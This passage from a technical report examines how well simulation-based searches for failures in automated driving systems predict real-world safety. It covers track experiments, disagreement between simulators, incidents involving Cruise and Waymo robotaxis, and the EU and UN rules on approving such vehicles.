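In the test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road at 1 m/s, stops partway and then walks on. Three numbers define each run: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). A run is unsafe if the centre of the car comes within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. For a pedestrian directly in front of the car, that threshold is about 40 centimetres from the bumper to the middle of their body.

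The search drew 1,294 tests at random from these ranges, and about 2% were unsafe in simulation. Fremont and colleagues then chose seven tests for the track. Two had failed, three had passed but had settings close to those of failing tests, and two had settings close only to those of safe tests. On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Test | Smallest gap in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Smallest gaps on the track |
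|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing 1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2 | 2.06–6.19 m |
| Failing 2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 3 | 1.58–3.24 m |
| Close to failing 1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 0 | 7.20–7.89 m |
| Close to failing 2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 0 | 3.40–14.38 m |
| Close to failing 3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1 | 1.94–6.36 m |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 0 | 2.79–8.50 m |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 0 | 6.36–9.00 m |

Five of the eight track runs of tests that had failed in simulation were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit a dummy. Of the 15 track runs of tests that had been safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were also safe.

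Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 24% to 91% for five out of eight runs and from about 68% to 99.8% for 14 out of 15. Both intervals assume that the runs are independent, but the eight runs came from only two tests, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Even so, the simulator helped to identify dangerous tests. If its results were unrelated to what happened at the track, a difference this large between the two groups would occur less than 1% of the time.

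Narrowing the first interval to about 10 percentage points either way would take around 90 independent runs. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up the equipment, and another half-day for about 25 runs.

The one unsafe run among the 15 is a case of false confidence. The car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres in the first track run, a very near miss. The simulated gap was larger than in one of the tests that the researchers considered clearly safe, so the only sign of danger was that tests with similar settings had failed.

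A failure on the track also doesn't confirm the cause of the simulated failure. In the run with the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. When the same test failed again, Apollo had detected the pedestrian but kept switching between yielding and going first. This switching accounted for four of the six unsafe runs. In the remaining run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

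Fremont and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and reality by taking the timings from four track runs and simulating each run five more times. They compared the paths on a scale where two paths a metre apart throughout score 1. The real car's path differed from the simulated ones by 0.9 to 1.4, while the simulated paths differed from each other by 0.2 to 0.4. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

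### The same disturbances on a small car

Small cars make many more physical tests possible. For *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella used a one-sixteenth-scale car, an 11-metre indoor track and a simulated copy of both. They trained three neural networks to steer the car from its camera images, with one version of each trained on real images and another on simulated ones. Every version could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

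They then disturbed the images while the car drove. Most disturbances were ordinary corruptions such as blur, fog or a change in brightness. The others were *adversarial* patterns, small changes designed to mislead a particular network. Each test consisted of one simulated lap and one real lap with the same disturbance, 642 laps in all. A severity score recorded whether the car left the track, how early, and whether it recovered.

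| Disturbance | Tests | Same severity | Worse in simulation | Worse on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corruption | 285 | 165 (58%) | 44 (15%) | 76 (27%) |
| Adversarial pattern | 36 | 20 (56%) | 16 (44%) | 0 |

With ordinary image corruptions, the simulator more often underestimated the problem than overestimated it. Blur, for example, made one network leave the track in 10 of 25 simulated laps and 18 of 25 real ones. With adversarial patterns, the simulator more often overestimated the problem. Stocco and colleagues suggest that these patterns work better on clean simulated images than on real ones, which are noisier and vary more. A search that alters pixels to mislead a network, like the one that steered a simulated aircraft off its taxiway, may therefore produce many false alarms.

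The car also failed 25 (29%) of 86 tests on the real track that it had passed in simulation. Some of these mismatches may be due to chance, because each test had only one lap in each setting. The real and simulated versions of each network were also trained on different data, so the simulator may not explain the whole difference.

Comparing only the networks' outputs would have missed the gap between simulation and the real world. In normal driving, the steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between the two, but the real car followed a less smooth path.

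### Four ways to test one car

Testing doesn't have to be either fully simulated or fully real. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared four arrangements using another small indoor car:

- In *software-in-the-loop* testing, the driving software controls a simulated car.
- In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, a real car moves across a real floor, but its software receives simulated sensor data.
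- In *mixed-reality* testing, the car uses its real sensors, and a program adds simulated objects to their data.
- In real-world testing, nothing is simulated.

The tests covered two driving systems. One was a single neural network that steered using camera images and had been trained on real images. The other used a laser depth sensor to detect obstacles and then planned a path around them. In an easy scenario, neither system failed in any arrangement. The table shows how many runs failed in two harder scenarios.

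| System and scenario | Real world | Software in the loop | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Laser, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Laser, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

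The camera system's failures on the bend were false alarms. They still happened when a real car was used with simulated images, so the images must have caused them rather than the simulated car's movement. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and the mixed-reality images scored 0.93.

Software-in-the-loop testing of the laser system missed failures that occurred in the real world. The simulated car completed every run, while the real car left the track twice and hit an obstacle twice. When the researchers gave the planner the obstacles' true positions instead of the sensor's estimates, the real car completed all eight runs, which shows that errors in detecting obstacles had caused the failures. The simulated sensor was too accurate to reproduce those errors.

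The simulated car also moved incorrectly. For example, its left turns had a radius 45% smaller than the real car's. But these movement errors mattered less than perception. When the planner was given the true positions, the difference between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres.

The camera system had the reverse problem in the unfamiliar room, where it failed every real run and passed every simulated one. The researchers think the simulator left out changes in the background that confused the network. But with only three real and three simulated runs, a split this complete would happen by chance 10% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their simulator's images were not fully photorealistic, which may have made the gap larger than it would be with an industrial simulator.

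Mixed-reality testing produced the same number of failures as real-world testing in every scenario. However, it needs a physical car, a tracking system and a suitable space, and every test runs in real time. A search that needs tens of thousands of runs would still have to do most of them in software.

### What researchers have measured

Comparisons that record both simulated and real outcomes are uncommon. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies of the reality gap in automated driving, chosen from 4,195 publications. About 76% of them try to reduce the gap. Of the 103 studies that try to reduce the gap but don't measure it, 15 contain no substantive evaluation of whether the method works.

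Most of the evidence concerns intermediate quantities rather than safety outcomes such as collisions. The review groups the measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Sensor data is the most common, with 107 studies comparing measures such as image similarity or how well a detector finds objects. Safety outcomes are reported in 34 studies. Only 61 studies report metrics from more than one family, and three cover all four.

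Improving a simulator on one kind of metric may have no effect on another. More realistic images may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error may turn a pass into a failure if the car was only just able to stop. To show that a discrepancy between simulation and reality affects a test result, researchers have to trace it from the sensor data through the car's behaviour to the outcome. Reporting several kinds of metric isn't enough. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend running the same tests in simulation and reality, then reporting how many passed in both, failed in both, or passed in only one.

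### Simulators that disagree

Comparing two simulators costs much less than testing a real car. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a simple simulator and a detailed one, using two driving systems that research teams also run on full-size cars. The two simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 62% of scenarios for one system and 79% for the other.

Nearly all of this agreement was on safe runs. The two simulators both reported a failure in only 1.7% of the scenarios, so the overall agreement gives little reason to trust either one about failures.

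In one set of tests, another car cut in front of the car under test. A faster, simpler simulator gave the driving software the exact positions of other vehicles, while a detailed one simulated the laser scanner that had to detect them. A search that used only the simpler simulator ran 3,675 tests and found no failures that also occurred in the detailed one. In the same amount of time, a search in the detailed simulator found 772 failures in 1,920 tests.

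Detailed simulators can also give different results for the same test. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested systems that keep a car in its lane. On one short road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in two others. When the researchers searched with a single simulator, only 47% of the failures they found also occurred in the other simulators.

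### Runs that don't repeat

The notation $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$ assumes that the same disturbances always lead to the same run, but often they don't. Fremont and colleagues' simulator was deterministic, but their five repetitions of each run still differed because of variations either in Apollo or in its connection to the simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco cite work by Amini and colleagues showing that driving tests quite commonly pass in one run and fail in the next.

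This variation makes false alarms hard to identify. The first failing test in the track experiment was unsafe in its first two runs and safe in the next two. Anyone who had seen only the last two would have called it a false alarm. A test that fails half the time will pass a single track run half the time, and will pass four in a row about 6% of the time.

A search can also miss a dangerous scenario if the system happens to pass it the first time, because the program may never test it again. Repeating promising runs reduces this risk but uses up simulations that could have explored new scenarios. Repetition doesn't correct a simulator's consistent errors. If a simulated sensor never misses an obstacle but the real one sometimes does, the results will give false confidence however many times the scenario is run.

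### Ways to narrow the gap

Engineers can *calibrate* a simulator by adjusting it until it matches measurements from the real vehicle. Calibration works only for the conditions they measured. The small indoor car turned differently to the left and to the right, and its simulator reproduced right turns much better. The researchers suspect that whoever calibrated it used mainly right turns.

Learned simulators generate images, traffic or laser scans from recorded data. The results can look realistic but contain objects or details that would not be there in reality. A simulator that matches the recordings may also be inaccurate when the car does something different from what it did in them. This is a particular problem when searching for failures, because the search deliberately looks for unusual situations, which are likely to appear in few recordings. Engineers therefore need to check the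 simulator's accuracy in the failures the search finds, as well as on ordinary drives.

Another approach is to accept only failures that occur in two simulators. Suppose that each simulator shows a failure in 20% of safe scenarios and misses 20% of real failures, and that their errors are independent. Requiring a failure in both reduces false alarms from 20% to 4% of safe scenarios, but raises missed failures from 20% to 36% of real failures. Investigating a failure in either simulator gives 36% false alarms and 4% missed failures. If both simulators make the same mistakes, for example because both use perfect sensors, neither rule improves on using one simulator.

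*MultiSim*, the method that Sorokin and colleagues developed for the lane-keeping systems, runs every test in more than one simulator and directs the search towards scenarios in which the system comes close to failing in all of them. This raised the share of failures that held across simulators from 47% to 70%. The researchers call these failures "valid", but they had no real car to compare them with. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their review that agreement between simulators doesn't show that they match reality.

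*SimFusion* uses predicted disagreement between a fast simulator and a more detailed one to decide which to run. A classifier, trained on scenarios that have run in both, predicts whether the two will agree on a new scenario. If the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence, the program uses the fast simulator. Otherwise, it uses the detailed one. On average, this found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as searching only in the detailed simulator. But when the researchers reran a sample of the tests that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one for an emergency braking scenario and 16% for a lane change. The method is therefore useful for finding failures, but its passes are weak evidence of safety. The experiments also didn't include a real vehicle.

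Physical tests are the only direct check, so engineers have to choose them carefully. Stocco and colleagues tried choosing them by each network's uncertainty, which they measured by switching off random parts of the network and recording how much its steering commands varied. Of the 86 tests that had passed in simulation, they selected the 42 with the highest uncertainty. These included 21 of the 25 that failed on the real car, while a random selection of 42 would have included about 12. The method needs access to the network, so it doesn't work with a black box. Fremont and colleagues chose tests close to known failures, which doesn't require that access, and found the near miss that their simulator had not shown.

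To find out how common hidden failures are, engineers also have to pick simulated passes at random and repeat them on the track. If 59 randomly chosen passes are all safe there, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the simulated passes would fail on the track. At the 10 to 15 minutes that Fremont and colleagues needed per run, this would take 10 to 15 hours. Showing with the same confidence that the share is below 0.1% would take at least 500 hours. Even then, engineers would not know how often pedestrians hesitate, because the track runs test only how the car responds when one does.

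## What if deployment differs from the conditions tested?

Even a simulator that matched reality perfectly would test a system only against the disturbances, probabilities and definition of failure that engineers had chosen. A search can therefore give a wrong answer if a disturbance has the wrong probability, an event is missing, or the safety property leaves out a harm. An estimate that was right at release can also become wrong later, as the software, the roads or other people's driving changes.

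### Wrong probabilities

When the oncoming car in the left turn starts at 10 m/s, the formula that Corso and Kochenderfer found requires a major acceleration in each of the first two steps. The model assumes a probability of 0.001 per step, so this happens in $0.001^2$, or one in a million, encounters. If the probability for real drivers is 0.01, it happens in one encounter in 10,000, 100 times as often. In general, if a failure needs $k$ independent events and each is $r$ times as likely as the model assumes, the estimate is too low by a factor of $r^k$.

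An estimate that treats steps as independent can be wrong even if the probability per step is right. Suppose drivers accelerate hard in one step out of 1,000, but a driver who accelerates hard in one step does so again in the next 90% of the time. Two hard accelerations in a row then have a probability of $0.001 \times 0.9 = 0.0009$, which is 900 times the probability for independent steps.

Wrong probabilities also change which failure a search reports as the most likely. Suppose the cars collide if the oncoming car either toggles its turn signal at the first step (probability 0.001) or makes medium accelerations at two given steps ($0.01^2 = 0.0001$). Adaptive stress testing would return the turn-signal failure. But if medium accelerations really occur in 5% of steps, the second failure has a probability of $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and is the more likely of the two.

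Corso and Kochenderfer's two crosswalk experiments differed only in the size of the sensor errors that the disturbance model allowed. The formula produced with larger errors included a mistake in the measured speed, and the other formula did not. An engineer would therefore look for the fault in the car's perception in the experiment with larger errors, and in the car's reaction in the one with smaller errors. Some of the difference may be chance, because genetic programming starts from random formulas.

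### Where the probabilities come from

Many disturbance models are based on expert judgement. For the traffic with four other cars, Corso and colleagues wrote that the probabilities should come from real driving data, but they had none, so they made larger disturbances rarer. At their probability of 0.001 per step, a driver accelerates hard about once every three minutes, for 0.18 seconds, which adds only about 0.5 m/s to the car's speed. Nobody could check that against experience, because real drivers don't press the pedal that briefly. An expert could more easily judge how often an oncoming driver speeds up for a second or two while someone is waiting to turn.

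Recorded data give a firmer basis, as in the ACAS X tests, where the simulated pilots were based on radar records. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) cites models learned from production data that reproduce how perception errors persist over time. But such measurements are expensive and apply to one set of hardware, so *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* used a sensor specification as an upper limit on the truck's perception errors.

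Such a limit gives a valid bound if the real errors follow the same pattern as the simulated ones but are smaller, and if shrinking all the errors in a run never turns a safe run into a collision. Any errors that cause a collision with the real sensor would then also cause one when enlarged to the size the specification allows, so the simulation can only overestimate the failure probability.

Smaller errors are not always safer, though. Suppose the truck collides only if it perceives the other vehicle 5 to 15 centimetres too far to the left, and a larger error makes it brake early enough to avoid the collision. With a typical error of 20 centimetres, the most the specification allows, 17% of runs fall in that range, compared with 24% for a better sensor with a typical error of 10 centimetres.

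Engineers can avoid the assumption about shrinking errors if they know that no failing trajectory is more than $M$ times as likely with the real sensor as in the model. The real failure probability is then at most $M$ times the estimate. But if the bell curve for the real sensor's errors is half as wide as the model's, it is twice as high in the middle, so $M$ is 2 for a single error. For 50 steps with two errors each, $M$ is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, which makes the bound useless.

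The specification also has to limit how long an error can last. Fifty independent errors would all fall to the left only about once in $10^{15}$ runs, but a misaligned sensor could cause that on every trip.

### Events that nobody included

A disturbance that is missing from the model has a probability of zero, so neither random testing nor a guided search will ever try it. If the missing event occurs in a share $\epsilon$ of real runs, and $P_{\text{model}}$ is the failure probability without it, then

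$$P_{\text{fail}} = (1-\epsilon)\,P_{\text{model}} + \epsilon\,P(\text{failure} \mid \text{event}) \le P_{\text{model}} + \epsilon$$

If the estimated failure probability is one in a million and the model leaves out an event that occurs in one run in 10,000, the true failure probability could be anywhere from one in a million to about one in 10,000. More simulations with the same model won't narrow that range.

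The noise in the truck tests could shift the perceived position of another vehicle but couldn't hide a vehicle or add a false one. Nascimento and colleagues point out a similar gap in some models of perception error, which start from real objects and therefore can't produce phantom ones. They ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with one of six kinds of false perception. Missed objects, blind regions, angular drift, phantom objects and delays all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought the cars closer to other vehicles without a significant rise in collisions, so a test limited to that error would have made the cars look much safer. The results come from one type of junction in a traffic simulator.

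A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involved a much longer chain of events. A robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, then dragged her along the road. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports commissioned by Cruise.

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
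|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian steps onto the crosswalk ahead |
| −2.9 s | A human driver in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres |
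| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

The robotaxi would not have touched the pedestrian if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. Its software had predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Engineers who see an event that way are likely to give it a tiny probability or leave it out. Koopman argues that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

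Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) and the version on the regulator's form, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), describe simulations that the company ran after the crash, but not how it had tested the software beforehand. They therefore don't show whether any earlier test included a pedestrian thrown from the next lane.

### Harms that the safety property leaves out

Koopman concludes that the attempt to pull over made the pedestrian's injuries much worse. Many searches end a run at the first collision. Corso and colleagues' method for several cars assigns a collision a failure probability of 1 and stops there, so what the car does next doesn't affect the result. A search that ignores collisions caused by others, like the one based on *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, might discard such a run.

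To count the dragging as a failure in its own right, engineers would have to let the simulation continue after the impact and add a second property. One possibility is that after any contact with a person, the car must come to rest within three seconds and stay at rest for a minute:

$$\psi = \Box\big(\text{contact} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,3]}\, \Box_{[0,60]}\,(v = 0)\big)$$

The test has to use the simulator's record of contact, not the car's. The Cruise software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision. If the rule kept the car still after every minor scrape, the car would block the road, so someone has to decide which collisions the rule covers.

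In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped for school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms, then drove on before the buses had switched off their signals. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) links this behaviour to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. A search that counted only collisions as failures would have classed all 12 events as safe. Its robustness score wouldn't have flagged them either, because a car can pass a stopped bus with plenty of room.

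The fault came from a conflict between waiting for school buses and not holding them up. Waymo had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, so a waiting car's software could classify the car as blocking the bus and move it out of the way. The fix ranks staying stopped for the bus above clearing its path. A safety property that covers both aims needs the same ranking, or a search will report a failure whether the car stays or moves.

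A stopped car can also do harm. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze at junctions without working traffic lights and blocked other traffic, as Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* A safety property defined in terms of collisions would rarely count a stationary car as a failure, and a simulation with only one robotaxi can't show what happens when many stop at once.

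### Changes after release

The feature that avoids holding up buses existed before the fault. According to Waymo, the cars began to drive on too early only when a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predict what other road users will do. This change made the feature respond in situations where it previously had not. Tests of an earlier version could not have shown this behaviour, because that version didn't have it. Waymo's report doesn't explain how the company tested the August release, so readers can't judge from it whether a search would have found the fault.

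Waymo finished installing the remedy on 17 November 2025, but some of its cars continued to pass stopped buses. According to a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, one car stopped for a bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Testing the driving software alone misses this kind of failure unless engineers add the assistant's wrong answer as a disturbance.

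In November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining whether Waymo's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has yet to establish what caused the later incidents.

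A move to a new city can change the failure probability without any change to the car. If $c$ stands for the conditions of a run,

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{failure} \mid c)$$

Suppose a car fails in one in 10,000 encounters with school buses and one in a million other runs. If buses make up 0.1% of runs, the overall probability of failure is about 1.1 in a million. In a city where they make up 1%, it is about 2 in a million. Engineers can recalculate this in advance if they know the new mix of conditions, but not if the conditions are new. Lung and Carlson report that after the first incidents, Waymo and the Austin school district reviewed the collection of data on school buses' light patterns.

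Roads also change from day to day within the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Their software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water, according to NHTSA's letter about the recall (2026). A June recall covered 3,871 vehicles that might enter closed construction zones on freeways, according to another NHTSA letter (2026).

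Other people adapt to the cars as well. Atlanta's school district has urged its bus drivers to be extra careful when they see a Waymo near a stop, as Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. That caution could make encounters safer than a model based on earlier recordings predicts. But if drivers learn that a robotaxi always gives way and start speeding up to get past it, the model will underestimate how often they do so. If major accelerations become three times as common, a failure that requires two of them becomes nine times as likely.

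### Correcting the model with field data

Engineers can use field data to correct the assumed probability of a disturbance much sooner than they can confirm a failure rate. If hard accelerations occur in one step out of 1,000, engineers will see about 100 of them in 100,000 steps, or five hours of watching oncoming cars. That is enough to estimate their probability to within about 10%. To estimate a failure rate of one in a million encounters as precisely, they would need about 100 million encounters.

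Engineers can combine an expert's guess with the new data. If they give the guess the weight of $b$ observed steps containing $a$ events, and then observe $k$ events in $n$ further steps, a standard Bayesian estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{a + k}{b + n}$$

Suppose engineers treat the guess of 0.001 as equivalent to 10 events in 10,000 steps, and then record 400 hard accelerations in 100,000 steps. The new estimate is 410/110,000, or about 0.0037. If steps are independent, a failure that needs two hard accelerations is about 14 times as likely as before. The engineers can also test the assumption of independence by checking how often one hard acceleration follows another in the recordings.

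A change in deployment conditions doesn't always require new simulations. In the importance sampling example, 510 of 1,000 runs ended in a collision, and each had a weight of 0.001/0.5. If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.0037, the weight becomes 0.0037/0.5, and the estimate rises from about 0.001 to 0.0038, apart from small corrections for the other four steps. Reweighting works only if the software stays the same and the stored runs include the disturbances in question.

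Comparing predicted and observed failures tests the whole model more directly, but it is slow when failures are rare. After its crash, Cruise used driving records and simulations to estimate that a collision with a risk of serious injury from the same fault could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drove another 10 million miles would have a 37% chance of seeing no such collision if the true rate is one every 10 million miles, and a 90% chance if it is one every 100 million. A clean record over that distance would therefore do little to narrow the estimate. The crash doesn't confirm the estimate either, because Cruise calculated it afterwards.

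The comparison works better for frequent, less serious events. If a model is right to predict 10 cases of hard braking in a month, the chance that the fleet records 20 or more is about 0.3%. Waymo's engineers found the school bus fault in October 2025 while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed stopped buses. The faulty release had reached most of the fleet weeks earlier, in mid-September, and the cars kept running it until the fix arrived in November.

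Field data also have gaps. A system that fails to recognise an event may also fail to record it correctly. For example, a tally based on the Cruise car's own classification would have listed its collision as a side impact. In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded the violations. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, mentions 19 incidents documented by the school district, while Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations. The two figures count different things, and calculating a failure rate from either would require the number of buses the cars met. Waymo's safety chief put that number only at "thousands" a week across the country.

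When an incident reveals a missing event, engineers should test variations of it as well as replay it, because accounts of a crash can differ. Cruise reported that the first impact threw the pedestrian onto the ground in front of its car, but Koopman found that she was at least partly on the bonnet before the car ran her over. A search that varied her position and speed would cover both versions.

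Records can also give a rough estimate of the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events and 40 kinds appear only once among them, the chance is about 40/10,000, or one in 250. The result depends on how finely people divide events into kinds, and it assumes that future events come from the same conditions as past ones. After a move to a new city, the old records can't support that assumption, so the counting has to start again.

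## What part does it play in decisions to put a system into service?

None of the main regulations and standards for autonomous systems requires developers to run an automated search for failures. Several do require them to look for dangerous situations beyond a fixed list, to show that their simulator is credible, and to monitor the system after release. Automated search is one way to look for those situations, alongside expert analysis and recorded data.

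### What the rules require

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs official approval before it can sell a fully automated vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions and is binding in every member state. It covers automated valet parking and vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route. Manufacturers could at first register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements for valet parking so that the limit could be lifted for that use.

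The 2022 regulation lists a minimum set of traffic scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing the road. Manufacturers must also generate scenarios to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations", including failures of any remote assistance the vehicle depends on. They can use recorded data or expert knowledge, and shouldn't limit themselves to values already seen in databases. Adaptive stress testing could generate these scenarios, but so could a team of engineers working through a list of hazards. People may also disagree about which situations are "foreseeable". Cruise's staff, for example, thought it unrealistic to plan for the events of the San Francisco crash.

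The rules on simulators are more detailed. A manufacturer has to compare its simulator with physical tests, identify the parameters that most affect the results, estimate the uncertainty and add safety margins where needed. It must also explore the inputs widely enough to find combinations that make the simulator behave unrealistically. A search program suits this task because it tends to find a simulator's faults anyway. The regulation sets no minimum level of agreement between simulation and reality, so the manufacturer chooses the tolerance and has to justify it. Approval can't rest on simulation alone, and the authority must conduct or witness a set of physical tests.

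In a footnote, the Commission suggests a target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk. After release, they must report serious accidents without delay and show every year that the vehicles' performance is consistent with the assessment made before sale.

The United Nations rules are newer, and the version that would bind carmakers directly is not yet in force. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the same requirements under two international agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft regulation on 30 July, and it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. NHTSA's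 *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, each country decides through its own procedures whether to adopt all or part of the text.

The UN rules require audited safety management, credible virtual test tools and continuous monitoring after release (UN News, 2026). The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). However, the draft contains no single performance figure, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the approach as relying more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety argument and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

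Aviation has had numerical targets for much longer. Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards for airliners requires catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which FAA guidance defines as about one in a billion flight hours or less. Engineers use such numbers mainly for equipment that breaks down. They don't normally assign a failure rate to mistakes in software design. Instead, they follow a development process that is stricter when a mistake could do more harm. The search that tested ACAS X looked for design mistakes, so its results complement the numerical target but don't show that a system meets it.

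The industry standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a working camera failing to detect a pedestrian. It requires developers to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, centres on the same kind of argument and lets the developer set the pass criteria.

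| Text | Simulation | Search for unknown failures | Proof that the simulator is credible | Failure-rate target | Monitoring after release | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU 2022/1426 | Allowed, but not alone | New scenarios required, any method | Required | $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, indicative | Required | Yes |
| UN rules | Used with track and road tests | Critical situations, no fixed procedure | Required | None; human driver as benchmark | Required | Not yet |
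| US section 25.1309 | Optional | Analysis of possible failures | Not specified | About $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, in guidance | Under a separate rule | Yes |
| ISO 21448 | Optional | Required, any method | If simulation is used as evidence | Set by the developer | Required | No |
| UL 4600 | Optional | Required, any method | If simulation is used as evidence | Set by the developer | Required | No |

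ISO 34502 is not in the table because it gives guidance, not requirements. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, it describes how to use scenarios to evaluate safety during development and applies only to limited-access highways.

### How results enter a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides this overall claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) stresses that the argument must also explain why the evidence, taken together, is complete enough to support the claims.

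Suppose a developer wants to show that a self-driving truck copes safely with cars that cut in front of it. The safety case might contain three claims:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The truck avoids every cut-in collision that the law requires it to avoid | Failures found by a search, and their repairs |
| Cut-ins cause fewer than $10^{-8}$ deaths per hour | A probability estimate |
| The tests cover the conditions in which the truck will drive | A coverage figure |

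For the first claim, the EU regulation defines which collisions a vehicle has to avoid. The *time to collision* is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. At the moment the other car cuts in, the truck must be able to avoid a collision if this time is greater than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ is the truck's braking (6 m/s²), $\rho$ is its reaction time (0.1 seconds) and $\tau$ is the time it takes to reach full braking (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.08 seconds. The rule applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

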